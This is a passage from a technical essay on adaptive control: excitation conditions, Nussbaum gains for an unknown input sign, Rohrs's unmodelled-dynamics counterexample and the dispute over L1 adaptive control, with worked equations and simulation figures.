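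Networks built from step functions or ReLUs (units that output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly after it) need a different test. Lekang and Lamperski, in *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions*, observe that papers often assume excitation without saying how to ensure it. Each unit switches on at a boundary in the state space. Their conditions require the state's path to cross every unit's boundary, one at a time, within every time window of some fixed length. ReLU units also need enough movement in each region between boundaries. For a deep network that adjusts all its layers, the excitation condition applies to the network's Jacobian, the derivatives of its output with respect to every weight.

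### Holding still

Many controllers are designed to keep something constant, such as an aircraft's altitude or a boat's cruising speed. The better they do this, the less their signals vary and the less they learn. *Composite learning adaptive backstepping control using neural networks with compact supports* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls the classical condition that signals keep varying "too stringent and often infeasible in practice".

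Partial excitation doesn't remove the conflict, although some papers imply that it does. *A Novel Adaptive Formation Control Strategy for Teams of Unmanned Vehicles* (2025) includes a lemma stating that any continuous recurrent trajectory in a bounded compact set excites the units near it. A recurrent trajectory is one that keeps coming back close to every point it has visited. Taken literally, this includes a constant trajectory, but a constant speed gives only one equation for the weights of all the units near it, so the lemma fails in the most ordinary case. Pan and colleagues make the more careful claim that recurrent paths are "almost always" exciting in this partial sense.

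*Real-Time Progressive Learning* (2023) argues that an analysis may assume partial excitation for any path of finite length, because imagining that the path repeats forever doesn't change the learning during the first pass. That is true, but repetition doesn't make a constant signal vary, and a theorem about exponential convergence guarantees little about a single pass that is much shorter than the time constant.

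### Shaking, stopping and leaking

A designer can add a small varying signal to the command, as Anderson's 1985 paper proposed. The signal makes the machine depart from what its owner asked for, which reduces comfort, uses more fuel and increases wear. It also has to be large enough to stand out from the disturbances. Emami and colleagues say that achieving persistent excitation in practice "is not straightforward", and that engineers instead perturb the system in its first moments to move the weights toward their correct values before the real task begins. With the plain update law, the weights can drift away again once the perturbation stops.

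Having fewer parameters to learn also helps. Åström describes an industrial controller whose process model has only two, so they are easy to identify in normal operation. But such a model is coarse, and people who choose a neural network have usually decided they need a more detailed one.

A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is small, which prevents noise from moving the estimates. Tsakalis repeated the simulation with a dead-zone threshold of 0.6, slightly above the disturbance limit. The bursts shrank considerably, but the error came close to 2 during the periods with the large command, when there was no disturbance. A more elaborate scheme used a second estimator to narrow the set of possible parameters. It kept the later bursts small and let the error converge to zero in the large-command periods. It needs more computation and a known limit on the disturbance, and its guarantees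 hold only for a plant that doesn't change.

Leakage stops unlimited drift, but in Anderson's example it pulls the estimates along the line toward the origin, where $\hat{b}$ is zero and the control law divides by it. The designer would have to make leakage pull the estimates toward a good prior guess instead. Hsu and Costa (1986), in *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor*, showed that bursts can occur even with leakage, and concluded that some established results needed revision. Espana and Praly also warn that a badly chosen dead zone or leakage term may not prevent similar behaviour.

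According to *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), excitation also plays a major role when disturbances interact with unmodelled dynamics. A counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues made this combination famous.

### Learning from stored data

A controller can keep learning from data recorded when the machine passed through informative conditions. Concurrent learning, which Chowdhary and Johnson presented in 2010, stores selected measurements and uses them in the update law alongside current ones. The stored regressors must span the space of weights, which a computer can check directly. The method also needs an estimate of the state's rate of change at each stored point.

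Composite learning avoids that estimate in the version by Pan and colleagues. Applied to the boat, it passes both sides of the plant equation through a low-pass filter, multiplies them by the filtered regressor $\mu_f$ and integrates over a window:

$$\Theta W^* \approx \int \mu_f\,(\chi - u_f)\,d\tau, \qquad \Theta = \int \mu_f\mu_f^T\,d\tau.$$

Here $u_f$ is the filtered thrust, and $\chi$ is the filtered rate of change of the speed, which the controller can calculate from the speed itself. The controller can therefore approximate $\Theta W^*$ without needing $W^*$, and can add the term $-\kappa\Theta(\hat{W} - W^*)$ to the update law, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Once $\Theta \ge \alpha I$ has held for a single window, a condition called interval excitation, the controller keeps that $\Theta$. The new term then contributes at most $-\kappa\alpha|\tilde{W}|^2$ to $\dot{V}$, apart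 from a correction proportional to the reconstruction error.

Like leakage, this makes $\dot{V}$ strongly negative when the weight error is large, but it pulls the weights toward $W^*$ instead of zero. The bound therefore no longer depends on the size of the ideal weights, which made up almost all of the quadrotor's leakage bound. The remaining bound shrinks with the reconstruction error but grows when excitation is weak (small $\alpha$).

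Pan and colleagues use bumps that are exactly zero outside a limited range, so the controller can determine which weights the path has involved. In their example with 343 units, at most 27 are active at once. As printed, the paper defines each unit as a sum of one-dimensional bumps, but the count of 27 requires a product, and with sums $\Theta$ would be singular on every path. The controller can check interval excitation by computing the smallest singular value of $\Theta$. The paper's claim that every smooth path provides interval excitation is too strong, since a constant path does not.

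The main drawback of using stored data is that the data can be wrong. If weed grows on the hull after the controller has stored its data, the extra term keeps pulling the weights toward values that fit the drag of a clean boat, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the pull stronger. If a disturbance resembles the plant's dynamics while the data are being collected, as in Tsakalis's simulation, the controller stores the disturbance's effects as if they were the plant's. Replacing old data lets the controller adapt to changes in the plant, but it again requires new excitation.

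*Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves exponential stability without requiring persistent excitation. The controller adjusts its estimates only in directions that the data have excited, which prevents them from drifting in the other directions. The Lyapunov function leaves out the parameter error in those unexcited directions, so the stability result covers fewer quantities than it would under persistent excitation. Applied to Anderson's plant, the same method would correct the estimates across the line but leave their position along it at the initial guess. That position sets the pole, and the theorem does not guarantee that the guess is good.

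## Nussbaum's controller, and not knowing which way the input pushes

Anderson's controller fails when its estimate of the input gain changes sign, although the plant's real gain never does. The controllers for the boat, the drone and the robot arm avoid this problem because their designers know how the input acts. If the boat's equation is written as $\dot{x} = f(x) + bu$, the earlier proofs set the input gain $b$ to 1. Most adaptive designs require at least the sign of $b$, and many also require a lower bound on its size.

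### A motor wired backwards

Suppose that someone swaps two wires and $b$ becomes −1. In the earlier one-weight example the plant was $\dot{x} = 3x + u$, the controller applied $u = -(1+\hat{w})x$, and the state peaked at 2.24 before falling to zero. With the wires swapped, the same controller gives

$$\dot{x} = (4+\hat{w})x, \qquad \dot{\hat{w}} = x^2.$$

As the state grows, the weight now rises, which makes the state grow faster. Along the solution, $x^2 = (4+\hat{w})^2 - 15$, and the state reaches infinity after about 0.53 seconds. Without learning, the feedback would still have pushed the wrong way, but the state would have reached only about 8 by then.

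The proof fails because the terms in $\tilde{W}$ no longer cancel, as also happens when the update law has the wrong sign. For a constant reference, and with $\tilde{W}$ measured from the weights that the rewired boat needs, $\dot{V}$ becomes $ke^2 + 2e\tilde{W}^T\mu$. Multiplying the update law and the feedback term $-ke$ by the sign of $b$, but not the network's term in the command, repairs the proof. The algebra doesn't give that sign, so someone has to find it by checking the motor.

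The size of $b$ matters when the controller divides by its estimate of the gain, because that estimate must stay away from zero. In Anderson's example, a known lower limit on $b$ ensures this. If the sign of $b$ is unknown, a lower limit on its size doesn't help, because an estimate that starts at 0.5 must pass through zero to reach a true value of −0.5. Brogliato (1992) mentions another approach, which modifies the estimates so that the controller never divides by zero.

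### Morse's conjecture

Logemann and Townley (1997) list a known gain sign among the four "classical" assumptions of adaptive control. The other three concern the plant's order, poles and zeros. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), A. S. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant of a standard linear class without knowing the gain sign. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) give the version of this conjecture for plants with one state and controllers with one adjustable quantity.

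The mathematician Roger Nussbaum refuted it the same year, in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). The controller tries both directions in turn, pushing harder each time, until one of them works. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give a simple form of the scheme:

$$\dot{x} = ax + bu, \qquad u = N(k)\,x, \qquad \dot{k} = x^2.$$

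The quantity $k$ never decreases, and it grows whenever the state is nonzero. The function $N$ swings between positive and negative values as $k$ grows. A common choice is $N(k) = k^2\cos k$.

To see why this works for either sign of $b$, multiply the plant equation by $x$:

$$x\dot{x} = \left(a + bN(k)\right)x^2 = \left(a + bN(k)\right)\dot{k}.$$

Both sides are now exact derivatives. Integrating from $k(0) = 0$ gives

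$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x(0)^2 + ak + b\left(k^2\sin k + 2k\cos k - 2\sin k\right).$$

The left side can't be negative. If $k$ grew without limit, it would pass through values where $\sin k$ is −1 and others where it is +1. At one of these two sets of values, depending on the sign of $b$, the last term is close to $-|b|k^2$, which eventually outweighs $ak$ and makes the right side negative. So $k$ must stay bounded. Since $k$ never decreases, it converges, the integral of $x^2$ is finite, and Barbalat's lemma shows that $x$ goes to zero without the controller identifying $b$.

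Berger and colleagues require the average of $N$ between 0 and $k$ to reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The function $k\sin k$ swings wider and wider but doesn't meet this requirement, because its average never goes much beyond 1 in either direction. With this $N$, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x(0)^2 + 3k + \sin k - k\cos k$, whose right side is always positive, so $k$ grows forever.

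### What the search costs

The same formula gives the peak exactly. Take $a = 1$, $x(0) = 1$ and $k(0) = 0$. For comparison, the table includes a controller for the case where $b$ is known to be positive, which applies $u = -kx$ with the same law for $k$. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) analyses this controller by a similar integration.

| | Known sign, $b = 1$ | Nussbaum, $b = 1$ | Nussbaum, $b = -1$ |
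|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the state | 1.41 | 2.32 | 7.13 |
| Final value of $k$ | 2.41 | 2.80 | 6.13 |
| Final feedback | $-2.4x$ | $-7.4x$ | $+37x$ |
| Peak if $x(0) = 0.001$ | 1.00 | 2.10 | 7.06 |

When $b$ is −1, the controller starts in the right direction, but $N$ reaches only about 0.55, too little to stabilize a plant with $a = 1$. As $k$ goes from 1.57 to 4.71, the cosine is negative and the controller pushes the wrong way, making the state grow at a rate of up to 12.6 per second. Once $k$ passes 4.71, the controller pushes in the right direction again, with far more gain than the plant needs.

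Both Nussbaum runs satisfy the same theorem, but the last row of the table is harder to accept in practice. A boat disturbed by a thousandth of a unit would still be driven to about 7 units, because wherever the boat starts, $k$ has to climb through the same range in which the controller pushes the wrong way. The known-sign controller has this defect too, in a milder form.

Brogliato calls the transients of Nussbaum schemes "quite violent". Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a related controller, of a type Mårtensson introduced, on this plant with $b = -1$. The output started at 1 and peaked at 300,000.

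Noise makes this worse because it keeps $k$ rising. Fu and Barmish added a sensor error of $0.25\sin 100t$ to a loop with $N = k^2\cos k$, and the loop became unstable. This error raises $k$ by about 0.03 per second even when the true state is zero, so $k$ eventually reaches values at which the feedback has the wrong sign. The state then bursts, as in Anderson's loop. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters found such bursts under arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances when $\dot{k}$ is an even power of the output $y$. With $\dot{k} = y$, a disturbance of $1000\cos 10t$ had only a marginal effect. Their theorem for that law assumes that the running integral of the disturbance stays bounded, which excludes constant disturbances such as a steady wind.

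A dead zone also stops the growth of $k$. In their survey of funnel control, Berger and colleagues let $k$ rise only while $|x|$ exceeds a chosen $\lambda$, at the rate $|x|(|x| - \lambda)$, and prove that $k$ stays bounded when the sign is known. The same calculation works for Nussbaum's gain. In the proof, a disturbance no larger than $D$ acts like adding $D/\lambda$ to $a$. With $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that adds 10, so the controller may have to search much further.

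A changing gain causes a different problem. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) notes that many Nussbaum proofs for time-varying gains hold only over a finite time interval. In the integral of $k^2\cos k$, each half-cycle of the search outweighs the one before it by a factor that shrinks toward 1 (3.9, 2.2, 1.8 and so on). In the run with negative $b$, $k$ would therefore keep growing forever if the input happened to be four times as strong in every wrong half-cycle as in every right one. To avoid this problem, the paper uses Nussbaum functions chosen to suit the ratio between the largest and smallest size of the gain. Choosing them requires some of the knowledge that the method was meant to do without.

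Fu and Barmish proposed switching among a finite list of fixed feedback gains, moving to the next whenever a monitored quantity fails to shrink. Suppose the boat's controller tries $u = -3x$ on the plant with $b = -1$ and checks after a tenth of a second. The state has grown by a factor of 1.49, so the controller changes to $u = 3x$ and the state decays. The peak is 1.5 instead of 7.1, and a smaller initial state gives a proportionally smaller peak. The designer must know a limit on the plant's order and a closed, bounded set that contains every possible plant. For the one-state plant, such a set excludes values of $b$ arbitrarily close to zero, so the designer needs a lower limit on the size of $b$ but doesn't need to know its sign.

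### A control command on both sides of its own equation

Neural designs usually start from a nominal gain $b_n$ and let the network correct it. The network then has to learn $f(x) + (b - b_n)u$, so the command $u$ is one of its inputs. The command is also calculated from its output:

$$u = \frac{v - \hat{\Delta}(x,u)}{b_n}, \qquad v = \dot{x}_d - ke,$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the network's output. A computer can try to solve this by putting a guess into the right side and using the result as the next guess. If the network is accurate, each pass multiplies the error in the guess by $1 - b/b_n$. The guesses converge if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which makes the calculation a contraction mapping. Emami and colleagues state the resulting condition for their controllers. The nominal gain must have the right sign, and its size must be more than half the true size. (An intermediate line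 in the textbook has the ratio upside down, but the final condition is correct.)

For a true gain of 1, a nominal gain of 0.8 multiplies the error by −0.25 at each pass, so the guesses converge quickly. With a nominal gain of 0.4 the factor is −1.5, and the guesses oscillate with growing error. With −1 the factor is 2, and the error doubles at each pass without changing sign. Any overestimate is safe by this test, but a nominal gain of 100 removes only one percent of the error at each pass.

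But the equation has exactly one solution in all three cases, $u = (v - f)/b$. Kim's 2003 Georgia Tech thesis, *Improved Methods in Neural Network-Based Adaptive Output Feedback Control*, showed that the same contraction condition, applied to an equivalent form of the equation, requires the nominal gain to have the *wrong* sign. In the form above, each pass subtracts the excess acceleration from the nominal command, which helps if the input acts as expected, while the equivalent form adds the excess, which helps if the input acts in reverse. Either version of the condition guarantees a solution, so the contraction condition can't be the reason a controller needs to know the sign.

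Yet Kim reports that in simulation an unknown reversal of the sign "invariably leads to an unstable response". The thesis therefore uses the mean value theorem to rewrite the modelling error so that it no longer depends on the network's output, which removes the problem of the command appearing on both sides. The sign of the gain then appears explicitly in the update law, as it did in the repair for the rewired boat. Kim and colleagues published a version for controllers that use only the plant's output. If that output doesn't reveal all the states, the network needs past commands as inputs. They suggest leaving out the current command, though this increases the approximation error.

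The new proof replaces the contraction condition with a limit on how fast the gain may change. Let $h = b/b_n$. In a one-state version, $V$ contains $e^2/2|h|$, so a falling gain makes $V$ rise even when the error is constant. Feedback of strength $k$ outweighs this if

$$\frac{2k}{|h|} > \frac{d}{dt}\left|\frac{1}{h}\right|.$$

If the gain decays exponentially at a rate $r$, the condition is $r < 2k$. With the drone's $k$ of 20, the gain could decay at any rate below 40 per second. The theorem doesn't cover an actuator that fails instantly or one whose effect passes through zero.

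### Designs that need only the sign

Sun and Zou avoid dividing by an estimated gain. They write the plant as $g(x)\dot{x} = f(x) + u$, where $g$ is the reciprocal of the input gain, and one network learns $g$. The controller multiplies by the network's estimate, so the control input stays finite even if the estimate is zero. Their Lyapunov function replaces $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ with an integral weighted by $g$, which is positive only if $g$ is positive. The theorem assumes that the sign of $g$ is known but doesn't require a numerical lower bound. It also requires a known function that bounds how much $g$ can differ between the actual and desired states, as well as the one for $f$.

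Chen, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing the control-gain assumptions of DSC design for nonlinear MIMO systems*, extend Lv's invariant-set method to plants with several inputs. They too say that only the gains' signs have to be known, but the designer again has to guess a parameter that depends on the smallest gain in the region. In their simulation, the guess is easy for three of the four gains because they exceed 1 at every state.

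The input can also be too weak to be useful even when the sign of its gain is known. The gain $e^x$ is positive everywhere, but at $x = -10$ it is about 0.00005. A boat with that gain would need a thrust command of about 22,000 to get an acceleration of 1.

### When the direction is really known

For an intact robot arm, the assumption is easy to defend. A torque on a joint accelerates that joint in the torque's direction in every posture, because the inertia matrix is positive definite. The masses and lengths of the links bound the size of the effect. The main risk is a wiring or software error, which a slow test of each joint would reveal.

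Aircraft are less predictable. When an aileron deflects downward, it adds lift to its wing, but the force on the trailing edge also twists the wing nose-down, which reduces lift. The twisting grows with airspeed, and above a certain speed it removes more lift than the aileron adds, so the aircraft rolls the wrong way. The Boeing B-47, a bomber with long flexible wings, had a speed limit at low altitude for this reason. Maintenance can also reverse a control. In November 2018, an Air Astana Embraer 190 took off from Alverca, near Lisbon, after technicians had crossed its aileron cables. The ailerons moved opposite to the pilots' commands, and the crew struggled for over an hour before landing at Beja. An adaptive controller whose update law assumed the usual sign would have learned in the wrong direction on that flight, like the one on the rewired boat.

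Loss of effectiveness is a milder fault than reversal. It played a part in the X-15 crash of 1967, and NASA later imitated it in failure tests on an F-15. A surface that keeps only a tenth of its effect still satisfies the contraction condition, because the nominal gain is then an overestimate. An increase in effectiveness is more of a problem. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of the airspeed, so a nominal gain that is correct at one speed is only half the true gain at a speed 41 percent higher.

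When a motor saturates, a larger command produces no more thrust, so the gain falls to zero. Kim assumes that the effect of the input is non-zero at every state and every command, which no actuator with limits satisfies. The thesis handles those limits separately with "pseudo-control hedging". The controller estimates how much of its command the actuator can't deliver and slows the reference signal by a corresponding amount, so the network does not adapt to the shortfall. The gain is also zero in the dead zone of the quadrotor's rotors, where commands are too small to produce thrust. If the dead zone is 1 newton wide, each rotor needs a command of about 2.4 to hover, so the dead zone matters only in hard manoeuvres.

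With several inputs, a sign for each one isn't enough. Suppose two motors drive two states through

$$\dot{x}_1 = u_1 + cu_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = cu_1 + u_2.$$

Each motor moves its own state the right way. But with $u_1 = -kx_1$ and $u_2 = -kx_2$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has loop gain $-k(1-c)$ and grows if the coupling $c$ exceeds 1. The contraction condition also fails at $c = 1$ if the nominal model ignores the coupling. The usual replacement for the sign condition is that the whole gain matrix, or its negative, must be positive definite. The coupling is moderate in the textbook's model of the NASA transport aircraft, where a rudder deflection rolls the aircraft about a quarter as strongly as an equal aileron deflection, and in the opposite direction.

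In some nonlinear plants, the input does not always push in the same direction. Berger and colleagues (2025) construct a plant whose response to an input $u$ is proportional to $u\sin(\ln(1+|u|))$, so the effect reverses repeatedly as the input grows. They prove that a certain feedback law stabilises this plant, and that it still does so with its sign reversed. They concede that the example may seem artificial.

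## Rohrs's counterexample, and the dynamics the model leaves out

An input that pushes a system the right way when it changes slowly can push it the wrong way when it changes fast. If a motor responds late to a command that swings up and down, its thrust swings too, but behind the command. When the lag reaches half a cycle, or 180 degrees, the thrust peaks just as the command reaches its lowest point. At that frequency the input gain has in effect changed sign, though a slow test of the motor would not reveal this. Actuators, sensors and flexible structures all add lag, and the designer's equations usually leave some of it out. Engineers call whatever the equations leave out unmodelled dynamics.

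In the late 1970s several groups proved that adaptive controllers for linear plants were stable. Egardt pointed out a lack of robustness as early as 1978, but the example that divided the field came from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at MIT. They presented it at a conference in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) and gave a fuller account in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

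### Two hidden poles

The designer believes that the plant is $\dot{y} = -y + 2u$, which engineers write as $2/(s+1)$, with $s$ standing for differentiation. The simulated plant has a fast second-order part as well:

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u.$$

The extra factor leaves slow signals unchanged and responds within a few tenths of a second. The controller has to make $y$ follow the output $y_m$ of a reference model, $3/(s+3)$, driven by the command $r$. It adjusts two gains by a law of the same form as the boat's:

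$$u = k_r r + k_y y, \qquad \dot{k}_r = -re, \qquad \dot{k}_y = -ye, \qquad e = y - y_m.$$

If the first-order model were true, the ideal gains would be $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$. The simulations started nearby, at 1.14 and −0.65. This plant is easy to control with fixed gains, since the feedback gain $-k_y$ can rise to about 17 before the real loop becomes unstable.

| Command $r$ | Disturbance added to the output | Result | Length of plotted run |
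|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable | 20 s |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | none | stable | 20 s |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable | 72 s |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | output appeared to settle, then became unstable | 560 s |
| 0 | constant, 3 | output settled with an error, then became unstable | 1,120 s |

Rohrs and colleagues report similar results for the other published algorithms they tried, including discrete-time ones.

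### The condition the plant violates

The stability proof requires a property called strict positive realness. In this loop, the tracking error is the output of a filter whose input is the current error in the control signal, that is, the errors in the gains multiplied by $r$ and $y$. A stable filter is strictly positive real, roughly, if it delays every sinusoid by less than 90 degrees. The tracking error then has the same sign, on average, as the control-signal error that caused it. The update law relies on this because it has access only to the tracking error.

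The designer's first-order model passes the test because a single pole delays a sinusoid by less than 90 degrees, but the real loop has three poles, which can delay it by up to 270 degrees. With the starting gains, the real loop's lag reaches 90 degrees at 4.1 radians per second and 180 degrees at 16.1.

Published proofs secured the property by assuming that the designer knows how many more poles than zeros the plant has. Rohrs and colleagues call this assumption restrictive and unrealistic, because models of physical systems describe phase very poorly at high frequencies.

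### How a fast command raises the gain

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output is exactly 180 degrees out of phase with the sinusoidal command. The model's output lags the command by only 79 degrees, so a small part of it is in phase with the command. The error $e$ therefore contains a component opposite to $r$, and the product $re$ is negative on average. The update law raises $k_r$, as it would if the output were too small. With the starting gains, the sinusoid raises $k_r$ by about 0.18 per second.

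A larger $k_r$ makes the reversed output larger, which makes $re$ more negative, so $k_r$ rises faster. The constant part of the command then produces too large an output, and the controller strengthens $k_y$ to reduce it. Adaptation also forms its own feedback loop, from the error through the gains and back to the error. In the simulation, this loop's gain passed 1 at the critical frequency while both controller gains still had values that would have been stable if fixed.

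The run at 8 radians per second shows why a lag of more than 90 degrees need not be fatal. The initial lag is 133 degrees, so the average correction starts out wrong here too. But stronger feedback reduces the lag at this frequency. Matching the plant's response to the model's at a single frequency $\omega$ requires

$$k_r = 1.70 - 0.0066\,\omega^2, \qquad -k_y = 1.20 + 0.061\,\omega^2.$$

At 8 radians per second, these gains are about 1.3 and 5.1, well inside the stable range, and the lag has fallen to 69 degrees. At 16.1 radians per second, the first gain is zero and the second is 17, which puts the loop at the edge of instability. No stable setting matches the model at that frequency, because the lag stays at 180 degrees at every feedback gain that keeps the loop stable.

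### How a small disturbance raises the gain

The disturbance runs are more worrying because the designer doesn't choose the disturbance. If the measured output contains a sinusoid of amplitude $a$, the error contains the same sinusoid. The product $ye$ then includes $a^2\sin^2\omega t$, which is never negative, so it always pushes $k_y$ in the same direction. With a constant command, $k_r$ also changes, following the line $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$, which keeps the average output correct. The feedback gain $-k_y$ drifts upward at an average of $a^2/4$ per second.

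For the disturbance $0.5\sin 8t$, allowing for how the feedback changes $a$, the gain reaches 17 at this rate after about 590 seconds. The plotted simulation ran for 560 seconds and shows the onset of instability. At 16.1 radians per second, the calculation gives about 80 seconds, and the plotted run lasted 72 seconds.

The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's amplitude, so a disturbance a tenth as large would take about 16 hours to cause instability. The margin also depends on the dynamics the model omits. With the fast part replaced by the less well damped $100/(s^2+8s+100)$, the loop remains stable only up to a feedback gain of 4.4. A disturbance of $0.1\sin 8t$ then caused instability in about the same time as the larger disturbance had before.

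Rohrs and colleagues trace both failures to the operation that computes new controller gains from the error, which multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If the signals share a frequency, the integral can grow forever while the signals stay bounded, so the operation has infinite gain. Low-pass filters do not solve this problem, because filtering the plant's output has no effect on it and filtering the error lowers the dangerous command frequency.

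### The dispute

The 1985 paper concludes that the algorithms, implemented as published, were "likely to produce unstable control systems" on physical machines. It recommends using them only where a known stable backup controller or some other safeguard can take over.

In a commentary that the journal printed after the paper, Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" and accepted the simulations, but explained the instability differently. As in Anderson's example, a constant command lets the two gains drift along a line of equally good values, and here the unmodelled dynamics make the loop unstable once the gains are large enough. Åström proposed a sinusoidal command, slow enough to avoid exciting the unmodelled dynamics and large enough to outweigh noise. His rule was "don't fit a model to bad data," so without such a command the controller should add a perturbation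 or stop adapting.

Anderson wrote in 2005 that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", which it could not do. Positive realness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as the run at 8 radians per second confirms. The failures with a constant command are bursts of the kind Anderson had already explained. Adaptive controllers were also working in industry, on plants that certainly had unmodelled dynamics.

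Rohrs and colleagues established that the proofs gave no assurance about physical machines. Their plant was stable and well damped, and a fixed controller would have had an ample stability margin. Georgiou and colleagues later generalised the point by proving that arbitrarily small changes to the plant, by a standard measure of distance between systems, can destabilise a conventional adaptive controller. Rohrs and colleagues did not establish that instability was likely in practice, however, because simulations with chosen signals don't show how often such signals occur, and industrial controllers usually included safeguards that the published equations lacked.

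Åström and Anderson explained the drift correctly, but the engineer still has to check that the excitation is mostly at frequencies where the model is accurate. Variation alone is not enough, since the 16.1 radian-per-second command that Rohrs and colleagues used also varied. They had anticipated excitation as a remedy and warned that the modelling error it tolerates "may be extremely small."

### Laws that tolerate small unmodelled dynamics

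The leakage term already described stops the drift. In the run with $0.5\sin 8t$, pulling both gains toward zero at a rate of 0.01 per second would hold the feedback gain near 7. But leakage can't protect against every command. At 16.1 radians per second, the wrong-way correction grows with the square of the command's amplitude while the pull toward zero does not, so a large enough command can overcome the leakage.

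Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most of the fixes from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or local, and often dependent on persistent excitation. Their own result covers any bounded command and any starting state, for a plant with one modelled state and a known input gain. The controller adjusts only the feedback gain and uses projection to keep it below a fixed limit. The designer chooses this limit so that the loop, including its unmodelled dynamics, would be stable with the gain held there.

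In the proof, a large error drives the gain to its limit in finite time. Near the limit, the gain is almost constant, so the loop behaves like a stable linear system and the error shrinks. If the gain later leaves the limit and the error grows again, the same sequence repeats.

The paper's conditions cover Rohrs's plant. If the designer knows that the modelled pole lies between −1 and 1, the conditions require a limit on the feedback gain of between about 2 and 13, and they also restrict how gradually the projection takes effect. Choosing the limit therefore requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits. The theorem guarantees bounded errors but not good tracking. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, applies the same idea to linear plants with several states, provided that sensors measure all the modelled states.

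More general guarantees have tended to be weak. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), Cusumano and Poolla solved the general problem in 1988, but their bounds grow so fast with parameter uncertainty that they guarantee only "a negligible amount of robustness." Specialists have also disagreed about what some proofs established. Khargonekar and Ortega wrote in 1989 that four earlier papers had failed to prove a margin that does not vanish. Ioannou, who co-wrote two of them, defended the results in *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers'* (1990).

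### The argument over L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control is designed to provide "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation" (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011, *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*). The controller predicts the plant's state and learns very quickly from the difference between prediction and measurement. A low-pass filter then removes the high-frequency part of the resulting command before it reaches the plant. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, this separates learning from robustness, so that only the processor limits the learning rate.

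Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, answer with a short piece of algebra. For a plant with one state, it starts from

$$\dot{x} = -a_m x - \theta x + u, \qquad \dot{u} = -k\left(u - \hat{\theta}x\right),$$

where $\theta$ is unknown, $a_m$ is the decay rate the designer wants and the second equation is the filter. Write $\hat{\theta} = \theta + \tilde{\theta}$. The plant equation shows that $u - \theta x$ equals $\dot{x} + a_m x$, so

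$$\dot{u} = -k\dot{x} - ka_m x + k\tilde{\theta}x.$$

Apart from the last term, this is a PI controller, the standard industrial controller that responds to the error and its running total. Its gains, $k$ and $ka_m$, do not involve the unknown $\theta$. If the signals stay bounded, the last term goes to zero. If the PI controller does not stabilise the plant, the L1 controller does not keep its signals bounded either. Ortega and Panteley add that the L1 controller's successes in applications are therefore unsurprising, since PI control is robust and rejects constant disturbances.

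In *L1-Adaptive control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) compared the method with standard adaptive control on a simple plant whose states are all measurable. They found that its filter worsens the bounds on performance and on the stability margin. They also argue that very high learning rates make the update law prone to numerical instability and less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

Hovakimyan's group replied on a University of Illinois web page that the theoretical claims were "still plainly wrong", and directed readers to a point-by-point rebuttal. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) also defends L1 control, against the objection that its filter gives the plant poles that the reference model lacks. The paper answers that L1 control places the filter ahead of both the plant and the predictor to avoid this mismatch.

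The best flight evidence comes from *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2010), by Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, including Valavani, who co-authored the original counterexample. They treated a small drone and its commercial autopilot as the plant, and had a computer add artificial unmodelled dynamics to the measured turn rate. In preliminary experiments, a conventional adaptive controller reproduced Rohrs's instability, and some established modifications restored stability. The L1 controller remained stable and predictable in simulations with the real hardware and in flight.

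Those flights don't settle the argument with Ortega and Panteley, because a robust PI controller might also have passed. Ortega and Panteley's algebra is easy to check and holds at every learning rate, but it covers only linear plants with constant unknown parameters. The Illinois group claims an advantage over PI control mainly when the uncertainty changes rapidly, and in that case the term $k\tilde{\theta}x$ need not decay. For the constant linear case, Ortega and Panteley have the stronger position. The L1 controller can have a sound stability margin, but it gets that margin by behaving more and more like a non-adaptive controller.

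### Why a neural network does not supply the missing states

Emami and colleagues describe the network as a compensator for "the effects of unmodeled dynamics and disturbances." That description is accurate for a force that depends on the measured state, such as drag, but misleading for a lag. Suppose the boat's propeller thrust $v$ follows the command $u$ according to $\tau\dot{v} = u - v$. At the same speed and with the same command, the boat may be accelerating rapidly or barely at all, depending on whether the propeller has spun up. A function of speed and command gives the same value in both cases, so the network cannot fit both, however many neurons it has.

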